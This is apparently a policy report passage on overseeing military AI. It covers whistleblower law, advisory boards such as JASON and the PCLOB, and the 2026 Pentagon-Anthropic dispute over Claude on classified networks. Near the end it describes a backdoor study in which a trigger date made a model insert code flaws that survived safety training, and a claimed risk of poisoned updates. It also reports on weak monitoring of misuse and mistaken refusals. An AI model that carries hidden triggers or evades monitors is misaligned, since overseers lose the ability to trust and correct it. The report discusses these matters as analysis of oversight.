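Despite its name, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 did not ban reprisals. President Obama issued the first specific ban, Presidential Policy Directive 19, in October 2012 because Congress had not extended the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 to intelligence staff, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In 2014, Congress wrote the directive's protections into law and allowed employees to report to members of the intelligence committees. It extended the protections to contractors' employees in 2018, according to *Whistleblowing Statutory Protections Selected Excerpts*,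 from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

The ban on reprisals covers roughly the five problems listed above, which is narrower than "urgent concern." An analyst could therefore have the right to tell Congress about a model that is unreliable but lawful, and still not be sure of protection from reprisals.

Agencies also make the final decision on reprisal complaints. An agency's inspector general investigates and recommends a remedy, which the agency head must "carefully consider" but may reject. The employee can then ask for a review by a panel of three inspectors general from outside the agency, but Perry notes that the panel, too, can only make recommendations. The 2014 law bars courts from reviewing clearance decisions. POGO argues that the lack of independent enforcement makes these protections ineffective.

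The route to Congress nearly failed in 2019. An inspector general found that a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine was credible, but the acting Director of National Intelligence held it back after Justice Department lawyers advised that it was not an urgent concern. Congress found out because the inspector general used a separate power to report the dispute. Congress has since given inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern.

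### Employees of defense contractors and AI companies

Contractors' employees have the strongest protection on paper, under section 4701 of Title 10, the U.S. Code's *Contractor employees* provision. They may report to any of these:

- a member of Congress or a representative of a committee
- an inspector general or GAO
- a Pentagon employee who oversees or manages contracts
- law enforcement officials, a court or a grand jury
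- someone at the company whose job includes investigating or correcting misconduct

The Pentagon's inspector general normally has 180 days to investigate a reprisal, and the agency head then has 30 days to decide. The agency head can order the company to reinstate the employee with back pay. If the agency head refuses, or 210 days pass without a decision, the employee can sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury.

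The burden of proof also favors the employee, who only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. An intelligence agency that revokes a whistleblower's clearance only has to show that it more likely than not would have revoked the clearance without the report.

An AI company's staff get this protection if the company is a Pentagon contractor or subcontractor. It could be disputed whether a developer that only licenses its model to a contractor counts as a subcontractor.

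The law does not cover employees of an intelligence agency's contractor if the report concerns intelligence activities, or if they discovered the problem while working for the agency. An engineer who finds a flaw in Maven under an Army contract could therefore take a reprisal case to a jury, but one who finds it under a National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency contract would have to rely on the weaker intelligence protections.

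The other exception concerns orders from the Pentagon. The ban still applies when an official asks a company to punish an employee, but not when the official has the authority to order the punishment and leaves the company no choice.

### Losing a security clearance

An agency can end an insider's career without firing them by suspending the clearance their job requires. The main precedent is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine base, because of his criminal record and past drinking, then dismissed him. The Supreme Court ruled that the board hearing his appeal could review whether the Navy had followed the required procedures, but not whether it was right to refuse the clearance. The Court reasoned that predicting who might betray a secret is a judgment for the executive branch, unless Congress specifically provides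 otherwise.

Egan was not a whistleblower, but in 2000 a federal appeals court applied the rule from his case to a State Department employee who said he had lost access to classified information because he had reported wrongdoing. The rule also weakens the law protecting contractor employees. If the Pentagon suspends an engineer's clearance and the company then dismisses the engineer, the company can truthfully cite the missing clearance as its reason. A jury would probably not be allowed to decide whether the suspension was justified.

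Judges have good reason to be cautious, since a mistaken order to restore an employee's access could expose a source. But a judge could ask whether an official acted in revenge without deciding whether the employee is trustworthy. Congress could authorize that narrower review.

### Secrecy agreements

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements were stopping them from voicing concerns about risks that were not yet illegal.

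No private agreement can waive an employee's rights under section 4701. But those rights cover only disclosures to the recipients listed in the section, so a company might still sue an employee who described a flaw to a university expert.

People with access to compartmented intelligence sign an agreement with the government, normally binding for life, to submit relevant writing for prepublication review. Officials then remove any classified information before anyone else sees the text. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book on the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government did not claim that the book contained secrets, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take all his earnings from the book. In 2021 a federal appeals court upheld the review system against a challenge by five former officials.

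A retired targeting engineer could write an article about Maven from public sources and still have to wait for permission to publish it. Prepublication review prevents accidental disclosures, since people who have worked with secrets for years can forget which facts are public, but it also lets agencies delay their critics.

### An engineer with a bad confidence score

Suppose an engineer at an AI company has a Secret clearance and supports a model on a classified network. The model has marked 200 vehicles as missile launchers, each with 95 percent confidence. If those scores were accurate, about 10 of the labels would be wrong. The engineer checks the vehicles against later imagery and finds that 80 were mislabeled. Officers who rely on the score are therefore approving targets they should question.

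The engineer first tells the company. Its managers can fix the model fastest, but they may not want to admit the problem just before a contract renewal. Colleagues who could explain the error may lack clearances. If managers call it a known limitation, the report could stop there and never reach the government. If the engineer told only a supervisor who isn't responsible for handling misconduct, the law may not protect the disclosure.

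The Pentagon official who manages the contract can demand a correction. But that official may have approved the model, or may answer that an officer reviews every target anyway.

The inspector general is more independent and can read the classified logs. The office might still decline the case as a technical disagreement, and the Secretary of Defense can block an inquiry that needs operational plans or intelligence. If the inspectors confirm the flaw, their report will probably be classified.

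The engineer may also report the flaw to Congress, but section 4701 does not mention classified information, so the recipient must still be allowed to see it. That rules out most aides. For a waived program, it rules out everyone in Congress except a few committee leaders, who could not make the flaw public.

If the contract is with an intelligence agency, the engineer can use the 1998 act, and a credible complaint should reach the congressional intelligence committees within about three weeks. It would not go to the armed services committees.

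Whichever route the engineer takes, the law protects the report only if the flaw fits a category it covers. The flaw may not count as a danger to public safety, because section 4701 does not define "public" and a court might decide that it excludes civilians in a foreign war zone. The engineer would be safer showing that the company broke a testing rule in its contract or hid the 80 errors from the Pentagon. Billing the government for a model while lying about its accuracy could be fraud, and a separate law, the False Claims Act, protects employees who try to stop such fraud. The engineer would have a weaker case if the model was inaccurate but the company had been honest about it.

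### The Espionage Act and Daniel Hale

None of these protections apply if the engineer gives the logs to a newspaper. Officials treat the press differently from cleared inspectors, who can keep a secret, because the enemy can read what a newspaper publishes.

Prosecutors would probably use section 793 of the Espionage Act of 1917. They would have to prove that the engineer had material relating to the national defense and willfully gave it to someone not entitled to receive it. For information passed on by word of mouth, they would also have to prove that the engineer had reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign country. The section does not mention classification, but courts have required proof that the government closely held the information. Each count carries up to 10 years in prison.

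Prosecutors do not have to show that the engineer wanted to help an enemy or that any harm followed. The act has no public-interest defense, and judges have generally kept defendants from arguing to a jury that the public needed to know. A judge can consider motive at sentencing.

Daniel Hale, the source of the Drone Papers, took the documents in 2014 while working as a contractor at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. In 2019 prosecutors charged him with five crimes, most of them under the Espionage Act. He pleaded guilty in March 2021 to one count of retaining and transmitting national defense information. That July a judge sentenced him to 45 months in prison.

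Hale told the court that he acted out of guilt over killings he had helped with as a drone analyst. The judge replied that he could have been a whistleblower without taking documents. He could have, but without them he could not have proved that the military counted unidentified dead as enemies. Official channels would also have suited him poorly, because the counting rule was arguably a policy, and intelligence whistleblower protections exclude policy disputes. Congress also did not specifically protect employees of intelligence contractors from reprisal until four years after he took the documents.

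### Do official channels work?

The case for internal channels is that they bring a problem to people who can fix it without alerting an enemy. DeVine adds that employees who trust the channels are less likely to leak. The Ukraine complaint is the best evidence for this view, because the person who wrote it used the official process and it led to a president's impeachment.

The record on reprisals is much less encouraging. GAO found in 2015 that the Pentagon's inspector general took an average of 526 days to complete a military reprisal investigation, almost three times the 180-day limit. In 2018 The Daily Beast described an unfinished review of 190 reprisal complaints at six intelligence agencies, which had upheld only one, after 742 days. The agencies were judging themselves, and a success rate of about half a percent is hard to explain by weak complaints alone, though some surely were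 weak. Both sets of figures are old.

In 2002 several former NSA employees and a congressional aide complained to the Pentagon's inspector general that the agency was wasting money on Trailblazer, software for sifting intercepted communications. Thomas Drake, an NSA executive, supplied evidence. The inspector general's 2004 report largely supported the complaint, but it was classified, so the public could not read it. Drake later spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, then dropped those charges in 2011 when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor.

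### Proposals for AI whistleblowers

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill sponsored mainly by Republican Chuck Grassley and Democrat Chris Coons, would do the most to help an engineer who reports a problem. It would protect people who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Employees could complain to the Labor Department and, if they had no final decision after 180 days, sue before a jury. Those who won would receive double back pay, and no company agreement could waive these rights. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, 2025) says AI companies' current agreements deter reports to Congress.

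The bill has no exception for defense or intelligence contractors, so it appears to cover classified work. But it protects only "lawful" acts and does not mention classified information, so it would not create a secure way to report such information. It does not list inspectors general among those who can receive reports, although their offices might count as law enforcement agencies. The bill also would not change the *Egan* rule on clearances. In May 2025, the U.S. Senate referred it to the committee on health, education, labor and pensions, which does not oversee secret weapons programs.

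In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the pending defense bill.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from the same month, would do less for the engineer. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes protection for employees who lawfully report a violation of federal AI law, but an unreliable military model may not violate any such law. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities. For three years, the draft would override state laws aimed specifically at developing AI models, which might affect state whistleblower rules.

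State laws cover classified work even less. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, protects some warnings about "catastrophic" dangers, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It likewise excludes lawful federal activity. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of workers the law protects. Sayidali and colleagues note that most other states, though not New York, protect only reports of legal violations. Even in New York, a state official would normally have neither the clearance nor the need to know required to read the engineer's logs.

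## What have cleared advisory boards achieved?

Advisory boards exist because officials want advice, whereas whistleblowers take secret problems to officials who may not want to hear about them. The government chooses outside scientists, executives and retired officers, gives many of them clearances, and sets them a question. Most boards see only what the agency decides to show them and cannot force anyone to hand over documents. An inspector general, by contrast, can usually choose what to investigate and has a legal right to records.

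A board's value as outside scrutiny depends on whether its members examined real systems or only discussed policy, whether they published what they found, and whether anyone had to follow their advice.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, partly out of concern that outside advisers could influence officials in secret. The act covers most advisory groups that an agency sets up or controls, if at least one member is not a federal employee. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2024) counts 1,021 such committees in fiscal 2023. Their members must represent a fair balance of viewpoints. Agencies may ignore a committee's advice, even when it is unanimous.

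Under the U.S. Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022), anyone may attend a committee's meetings and read its minutes, drafts and working papers, subject to FOIA's exemptions. An agency head may close any part of a meeting that would reveal classified information, but must give the reasons in writing. The committee must then issue a summary of its activities at least once a year. A federal official approves each agenda, attends each meeting, and can end it if they think that is in the public interest.

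The act does not apply to the CIA's advisory committees, according to the legal guide *Federal Advisory Committee Act*. The act also exempts subcommittees that report to a parent committee rather than to an official, so a small group can do most of the work in private before the full committee votes.

### JASON

JASON is a group of about 60 scientists with top-secret clearances who spend each summer in La Jolla, California, working on government studies, according to Prothom Alo's *Trump's war on science*. It does not operate under the act. The government hires it through a contract managed by the nonprofit MITRE, and its members choose their own colleagues. The Federation of American Scientists (2020) credited this with keeping out political allies like those the first Trump administration had appointed to another Pentagon board.

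In January 2017, a few months before Project Maven began, JASON published *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*. The Pentagon had asked the group four yes-or-no questions about progress toward artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that could do any intellectual task a person can. Although its members held clearances, every briefing they received was unclassified. Most of the briefings came from academics, and none covered a weapon or program that the Pentagon was developing.

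JASON went well beyond the four questions and warned that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, was weak on what engineers call the "ilities," such as reliability, maintainability and verifiability. A trained network is millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can work out from them how it will respond to every possible input. Two networks trained differently for the same job will probably disagree on unusual cases.

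JASON described an experiment in which a model identified a panda in a photograph with 57.7 percent confidence. Researchers then added a faint pattern calculated to push the model toward a different answer. The picture still looked like a panda to a person, but the model now identified it as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. JASON wrote that the military probably could not tolerate such mistakes, and recommended that testers look for failures outside the conditions a system was designed for. It also wanted the Pentagon to save operational data for research.

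This was good advice about reliability, and anyone could read it. The Pentagon's operational testing office did not issue its manual on testing AI until almost eight years later, and it is unclear whether JASON influenced it. JASON also recommended only modest spending on general intelligence because the field was not advancing rapidly. That judgment has aged badly, since general-purpose models now run on classified networks.

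JASON's independence does not protect its funding. In April 2019 the Pentagon confirmed that it was ending the group's long-running contract (Defense News, *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract*, 2019). The agency that maintains American nuclear weapons became a temporary sponsor. That December Congress directed the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019).

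JASON was still active in March 2026, when it completed a study of aging plutonium in nuclear weapons. The executive summary, *Plutonium Aging* (JASON, 2026), is unclassified, but its cover restricts it to the nuclear agency and its contractors. Sponsors can withhold studies of even harmless subjects. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported that the Agriculture Department refused to release an unclassified JASON study of crop production, saying it was internal advice.

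### The Defense Science Board

The Defense Science Board, founded in 1956, advised the Pentagon through task forces of outside experts, who could receive classified briefings from the offices that ran weapons programs. Its review of the Patriot's friendly-fire losses is the clearest case of a Pentagon advisory board examining mistaken killings by an automated weapon and publishing some of its findings.

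The board's broader studies of autonomy were mostly about how the military could use more of it. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force concluded that the military was making too little use of autonomy in its drones and robots. It advised officials to stop ranking machines by "levels of autonomy" and instead specify which decisions the person and the machine would each make, and it called for new testing methods. In a 2016 study, the board urged the Pentagon to adopt autonomy faster. It saw lack of trust as a major obstacle and attributed this partly to the difficulty of auditing what the machines had done.

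Another report that year, on unmanned undersea vehicles, observed that a vehicle's autonomous software is less risky if the vehicle can communicate occasionally, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2017). Such findings can help designers, but someone judging a particular system would learn more from the short summary on the Patriot.

### The Defense Innovation Board and the AI principles

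The Defense Innovation Board, created in 2016, drew its members from universities and industry. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was its first chair. In 2018 the Pentagon asked it to propose ethical principles for military AI, a few months after Google employees protested against Project Maven.

The consultation was unusually open. Over 15 months, the board held two public listening sessions at universities and three discussions with experts, including human rights lawyers, arms control activists and retired generals. It received almost 200 pages of public comments. In a classified session, members also tested the draft principles against current intelligence about how armed forces might use AI, but they did not test any software.

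The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, which the board approved in October 2019, set five goals:

- Responsible: people exercise appropriate judgment and remain responsible for what AI systems do.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would harm people.
- Traceable: technical experts understand the systems, and can audit the methods and data behind them.
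- Reliable: each system has a defined use, and the department tests it for that use throughout its life.
- Governable: systems can detect and avoid unintended harm, and people or software can switch them off if they misbehave.

The Pentagon adopted the five principles in February 2020, a more direct effect on policy than most boards can show. GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* described the adopted version as almost identical to the board's, though the department changed "should" to "will" in at least one principle.

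But outsiders had no way to enforce the principles. Four years after the military adopted traceability as a goal, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi died near a target it struck, and the military later said it had no way of knowing whether AI had been involved. An official could argue that the principle did not require a record of each strike, because it was mainly about how systems are built, and no outside body had the authority to decide whether that reading was correct.

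The Pentagon can also drop the principles as easily as it adopted them. Its January 2026 AI strategy does not mention them, according to Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026).

### One board in place of two

In April 2025 Hegseth dismissed the members of the Pentagon's advisory boards. In January 2026 he merged the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board into the Science, Technology and Innovation Board. The Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) justified the merger as a way to end delays caused by overlapping groups. In a later announcement, the department promised "one voice for innovation" in place of competing recommendations. A single recommendation may help an official who wants a quick answer, but disagreement between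 two boards can alert Congress and the public to an unresolved question.

The charter of the Science, Technology and Innovation Board allows up to 40 members, and Hegseth had appointed 33 by the second round of appointments. The board may work only on specific written tasks from the Secretary, the deputy secretary, or the under secretary for research and engineering, so it cannot study Maven's false alarms unless one of them asks it to. It sends its advice through the under secretary, who now also oversees the Pentagon's AI office, so a study criticizing that office would have to go through the official responsible for it.

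None of the first tasks the department announced is specifically about AI. One concerns a missile test site on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, and another concerns how the department delivers software. The board scheduled a three-day meeting on Kwajalein for July 2026 and closed all of it to the public. The Federal Register's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) explains that classified and unclassified material were too "intertwined" to discuss separately. The notice did disclose the subject, the place and the chair's name, which is more than anyone outside the government learns about many classified reviews.

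### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018 to recommend policy to Congress and the President. Schmidt chaired this body too, and its 15 members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. According to EPIC, a privacy group that sued the commission in September 2019, it held every meeting in private for its first year.

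The group won twice in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. In December 2019 a judge ruled that the commission was an agency and had to answer FOIA requests. In *EPIC v. AI Commission* (2020), the same judge ruled that it was also an advisory committee, subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act as well as FOIA. The commission then had to hold public meetings, and it gave EPIC thousands of pages of records.

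The commission's final report, published in March 2021, recommended raising civilian spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 and opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons. It also called for better testing and for safeguards on the government's use of AI. Congress enacted a number of its proposals. The commission published far more than most boards and had more influence, but it worked on national policy and did not publish an evaluation of any classified system. It closed in October 2021, as planned.

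### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is more like an inspector than the other bodies are. Congress created it on the recommendation of the 9/11 Commission to check whether counterterrorism programs respect privacy and civil liberties. It has up to five members, who serve six-year terms. The law gives it access to agency records, including classified ones, and it can choose its own subjects.

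In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published a report on the National Security Agency's bulk collection of telephone records. Its members had examined the program with access to classified information. They found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States, and a majority concluded that it was illegal and should end. Congress ended the program the next year. The board's advice was not binding, and the board could write so freely partly because Edward Snowden had already exposed the program. The report is still the best evidence that cleared outsiders can study a secret program while it is running and tell the public whether it is effective.

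The board held a public forum on AI in counterterrorism in 2024, but it has not published a comparable study of a military AI system. Its mandate would make that difficult, because it would cover a model that searches Americans' messages for terrorists but probably not one that chooses targets in Iran.

In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democrats, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams, and no quorum. Without a quorum, the board cannot open new investigations or issue reports in its own name. Williams called its remaining work a "sub-quorum" workload, according to Privacy Daily's *Fired Democratic PCLOB Member Considering Legal Action* (2025).

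Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May a judge ruled their removal unlawful and ordered them reinstated. The law does not expressly protect members from dismissal, but the judge reasoned that Congress could not have meant to let the President dismiss members of an expert, nonpartisan watchdog at will (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). An appeals panel suspended the order in July (D.C. Circuit, 2025). By late September the appeals court had put the case on hold while the Supreme Court considered a similar dispute, according to *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025).

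### Quiet advice and interested advisers

Defenders of private advice, like supporters of closed hearings in Congress, expect it to make officials more candid. Officials can also correct a mistake more easily if nobody has announced it. JASON's work on nuclear testing supports this view. In 1995 its members used secret weapons data to conclude that the United States could keep its existing warheads reliable without test explosions. President Clinton endorsed a complete test ban that August. But JASON had also published an unclassified summary, so the public knew the conclusion even though the data stayed secret.

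When advice is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it did any good. In 1966 four JASON scientists studied whether the United States should use small nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and argued strongly against it. The country never used them, but the study stayed secret for more than three decades and its influence is still uncertain. Outsiders might similarly be unable to tell whether a board had persuaded commanders to stop using a bad targeting model or had warned them about it and been ignored.

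Critics also object to who gives the advice. In 2021 a commission that included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle urged the government to invest heavily in AI. A year later, the four companies won shares of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion. Nobody has shown that the commission's work helped them win it. People who build AI are among the few who understand it well, and a board without them could easily overlook a technical flaw.

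Ethics rules deal with only part of the problem. The new science board's charter keeps its members out of individual purchases, but a general recommendation to buy more autonomous drones can still enrich a drone maker. Publishing members' financial interests along with their advice would help readers judge the advice. Appointing more experts who have nothing to sell, such as academic specialists in testing, would also help.

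Around the start of October 2026, Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study of automated and AI-powered weapons, with roles for Elon Musk of SpaceX and Palmer Luckey of the weapons company Anduril. *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (McQue and Bowman, 2026) reported that both companies could benefit from the study's recommendations. Three watchdog groups have sued, arguing that the panel lacks transparency and balance (Terrill, 2026, *Lawsuit says Pentagon’s future warfare panel lacks transparency and balance*).

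Scott Amey of the Project On Government Oversight, one of the groups, said in Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026) that the Pentagon was trying to present the panel as a kind of contractor's service. Amey argued that the memo setting out the panel's work did not support that description. If the court accepts it, the panel may not have to open its meetings or balance its membership.

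## What can an AI developer see once its model runs on a classified network?

The company that built a frontier model usually knows more about how it fails than any advisory board does. With most customers, the company can also watch for misuse and fix mistakes as they appear, but on a classified network it can do much less. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought in court over how much power a developer keeps on such a network. According to Anthropic, its model Claude was then the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems.

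### From the developer to the officer's screen

A frontier model needs racks of specialized chips, which agencies mostly rent from cloud companies. Amazon and Microsoft run separate data centers for Secret and Top Secret work, and these have no connection to the public internet. Once a copy of the model is installed there, the developer cannot access it from its own offices.

Before Anthropic could do secret work, the Pentagon vetted it for 18 months and granted it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic also made Claude Gov, a special version of Claude that the department began using in March 2025. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says that ordinary Claude may refuse to work with classified material and that the company trained Claude Gov to handle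 it better.

Before a new version goes into service, the cloud provider and the Pentagon test its security. They also give it realistic prompts and compare its answers with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

An integrator, which for Maven was Palantir, then connects the model to the software that officers use. When an officer asks a question, Palantir's software can add intelligence reports to it, send both to the model and display the reply. The developer may have a contract only with the integrator and no direct contact with the unit using its model.

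The installed model does not change by itself. To improve it, Anthropic must train a replacement, which goes through testing again. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said in a sworn statement that the company has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" (AI News, *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War*, 2026). He added that Anthropic can supply updates only if the government and the cloud provider approve them.

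### What the developer can no longer see

The California court treated most of these facts as undisputed. The table compares them with what AI companies can generally do for ordinary customers.

| Safeguard | Ordinary customers | Claude on classified networks |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of prompts and replies | Staff can often review suspicious ones, though some business contracts limit this | Anthropic cannot see them |
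| Abuse classifiers (software that scores requests for signs of misuse) | Can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes block it | A monitor records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot read them and the monitor cannot block anything |
| Account bans | The company can cut off a user | Anthropic cannot shut off an installed model |
| Updates | The company decides when to make them | The government and the cloud provider must approve them |
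| Trained refusals | Present | Present, but adjusted for national security work |
| Usage policy | A contract, backed by the tools above | A contract only |

If Anthropic has trained Claude to decline a certain request, Claude should usually decline it on a classified network too, whether or not anyone is watching, because trained refusals are part of the model. But refusals can be mistaken. In 2025 ordinary Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency's suppliers to fix the problem. If this had happened on a classified network, Anthropic would have needed someone to describe the problem without revealing the prompts.

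The military also has good reason to want fewer refusals, since an analyst studying an enemy's bombs has to ask about bombs. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the military wanted an OpenAI tool with "minimal refusal rates," according to records The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Reducing refusals would weaken the safeguard that depends least on the developer seeing how its model is used.

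A classifier can also run on a classified network, but someone has to review the requests it flags. Suppose officers send a model a million requests a month, of which 100 break the usage policy. A classifier that catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other requests would flag about 1,090, of which 90 would be real violations. The reviewer would have to read all 1,090 to find those 90, and would need a clearance, a need to know, and perhaps access to several compartments. The Pentagon could assign its own staff to read Claude Gov's risk scores, but it has not said publicly whether anyone read them.

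### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's restrictions for about two years. In July 2025 it awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for defense work allowed uses including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but still barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

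That fall, the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the department's general-purpose AI platform. The Pentagon now wanted permission for "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping those two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where an error could kill American troops or civilians. On surveillance, Anthropic worried that existing law did not account for software able to analyze enormous quantities of data about Americans, so a use could be lawful and still be one the company considered dangerous. In its complaint, reproduced by the blog Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2026), Anthropic also said it had never tested Claude for either use.

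The Pentagon held that the government decides which lawful missions to carry out and that a supplier should not get a say. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei on February 24, 2026 that the department's other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over it. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander facing incoming missiles could not wait for that call. Anthropic denies ever asking for a role in approving operations.

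After American forces captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro in January, an Anthropic executive increased the mistrust by asking a contractor about Claude's part in the operation. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. The court found no explanation in the government's record of what had worried the executive, and no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop anything. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

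Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous to use, and the second implied that the military could not do without it. On February 26, Amodei replied that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions," but that current technology could not safely support some uses.

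The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth ordered the designation and said no military contractor could do business with the company. The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Claude. The war with Iran began the day after these orders, while Claude was still in use.

### Two designations and two courts

On March 3 Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines the risk more broadly. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under the 2018 act, so Anthropic sued there as well as in California.

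In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in March, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public statements, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, though department rules assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible deal, writing, "I think we are very close here."

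The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it 2–1 on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the 2018 act "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority also found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. It had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand.

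Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the act covered deception and subversion, and did not apply to a contractor that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk a designation.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026). The Pentagon can exclude Anthropic until a court rules otherwise.

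By then it had mostly finished doing so. On September 10, Michael said the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other suppliers and would finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven had switched months earlier, and its users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute. His view is sensible because any single supplier can fall behind or fail.

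### Is a supplier that can change a model a risk?

Michael first told the California court that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic could "poison" the next version before delivering it. The D.C. Circuit accepted that an update could be a risk. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the court said the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that are never updated.

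This argument is technically sound. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a model could learn to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. A tester who never tried the second date would have missed the flaws. A developer with a grudge could hide a similar trigger, and the Pentagon could not be sure of finding it.

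But any developer could do the same. The government conceded to Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of the company as its only reason for singling Anthropic out. Anthropic replied that a real saboteur would have signed the contract quietly. The government also kept using Claude in the war and discussing Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy. The danger of a poisoned update is therefore a good reason to test every supplier's models and keep more than one supplier, but a weak reason to exclude the one that objected in public.

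The D.C. Circuit's reading also makes a developer's safeguards look like a threat, because a company that can detect and block misuse has more power to "deny" the military a function. Anthropic told the court that it could do neither, which helped its defense but also meant that it could not check whether the Pentagon was following the two restrictions.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

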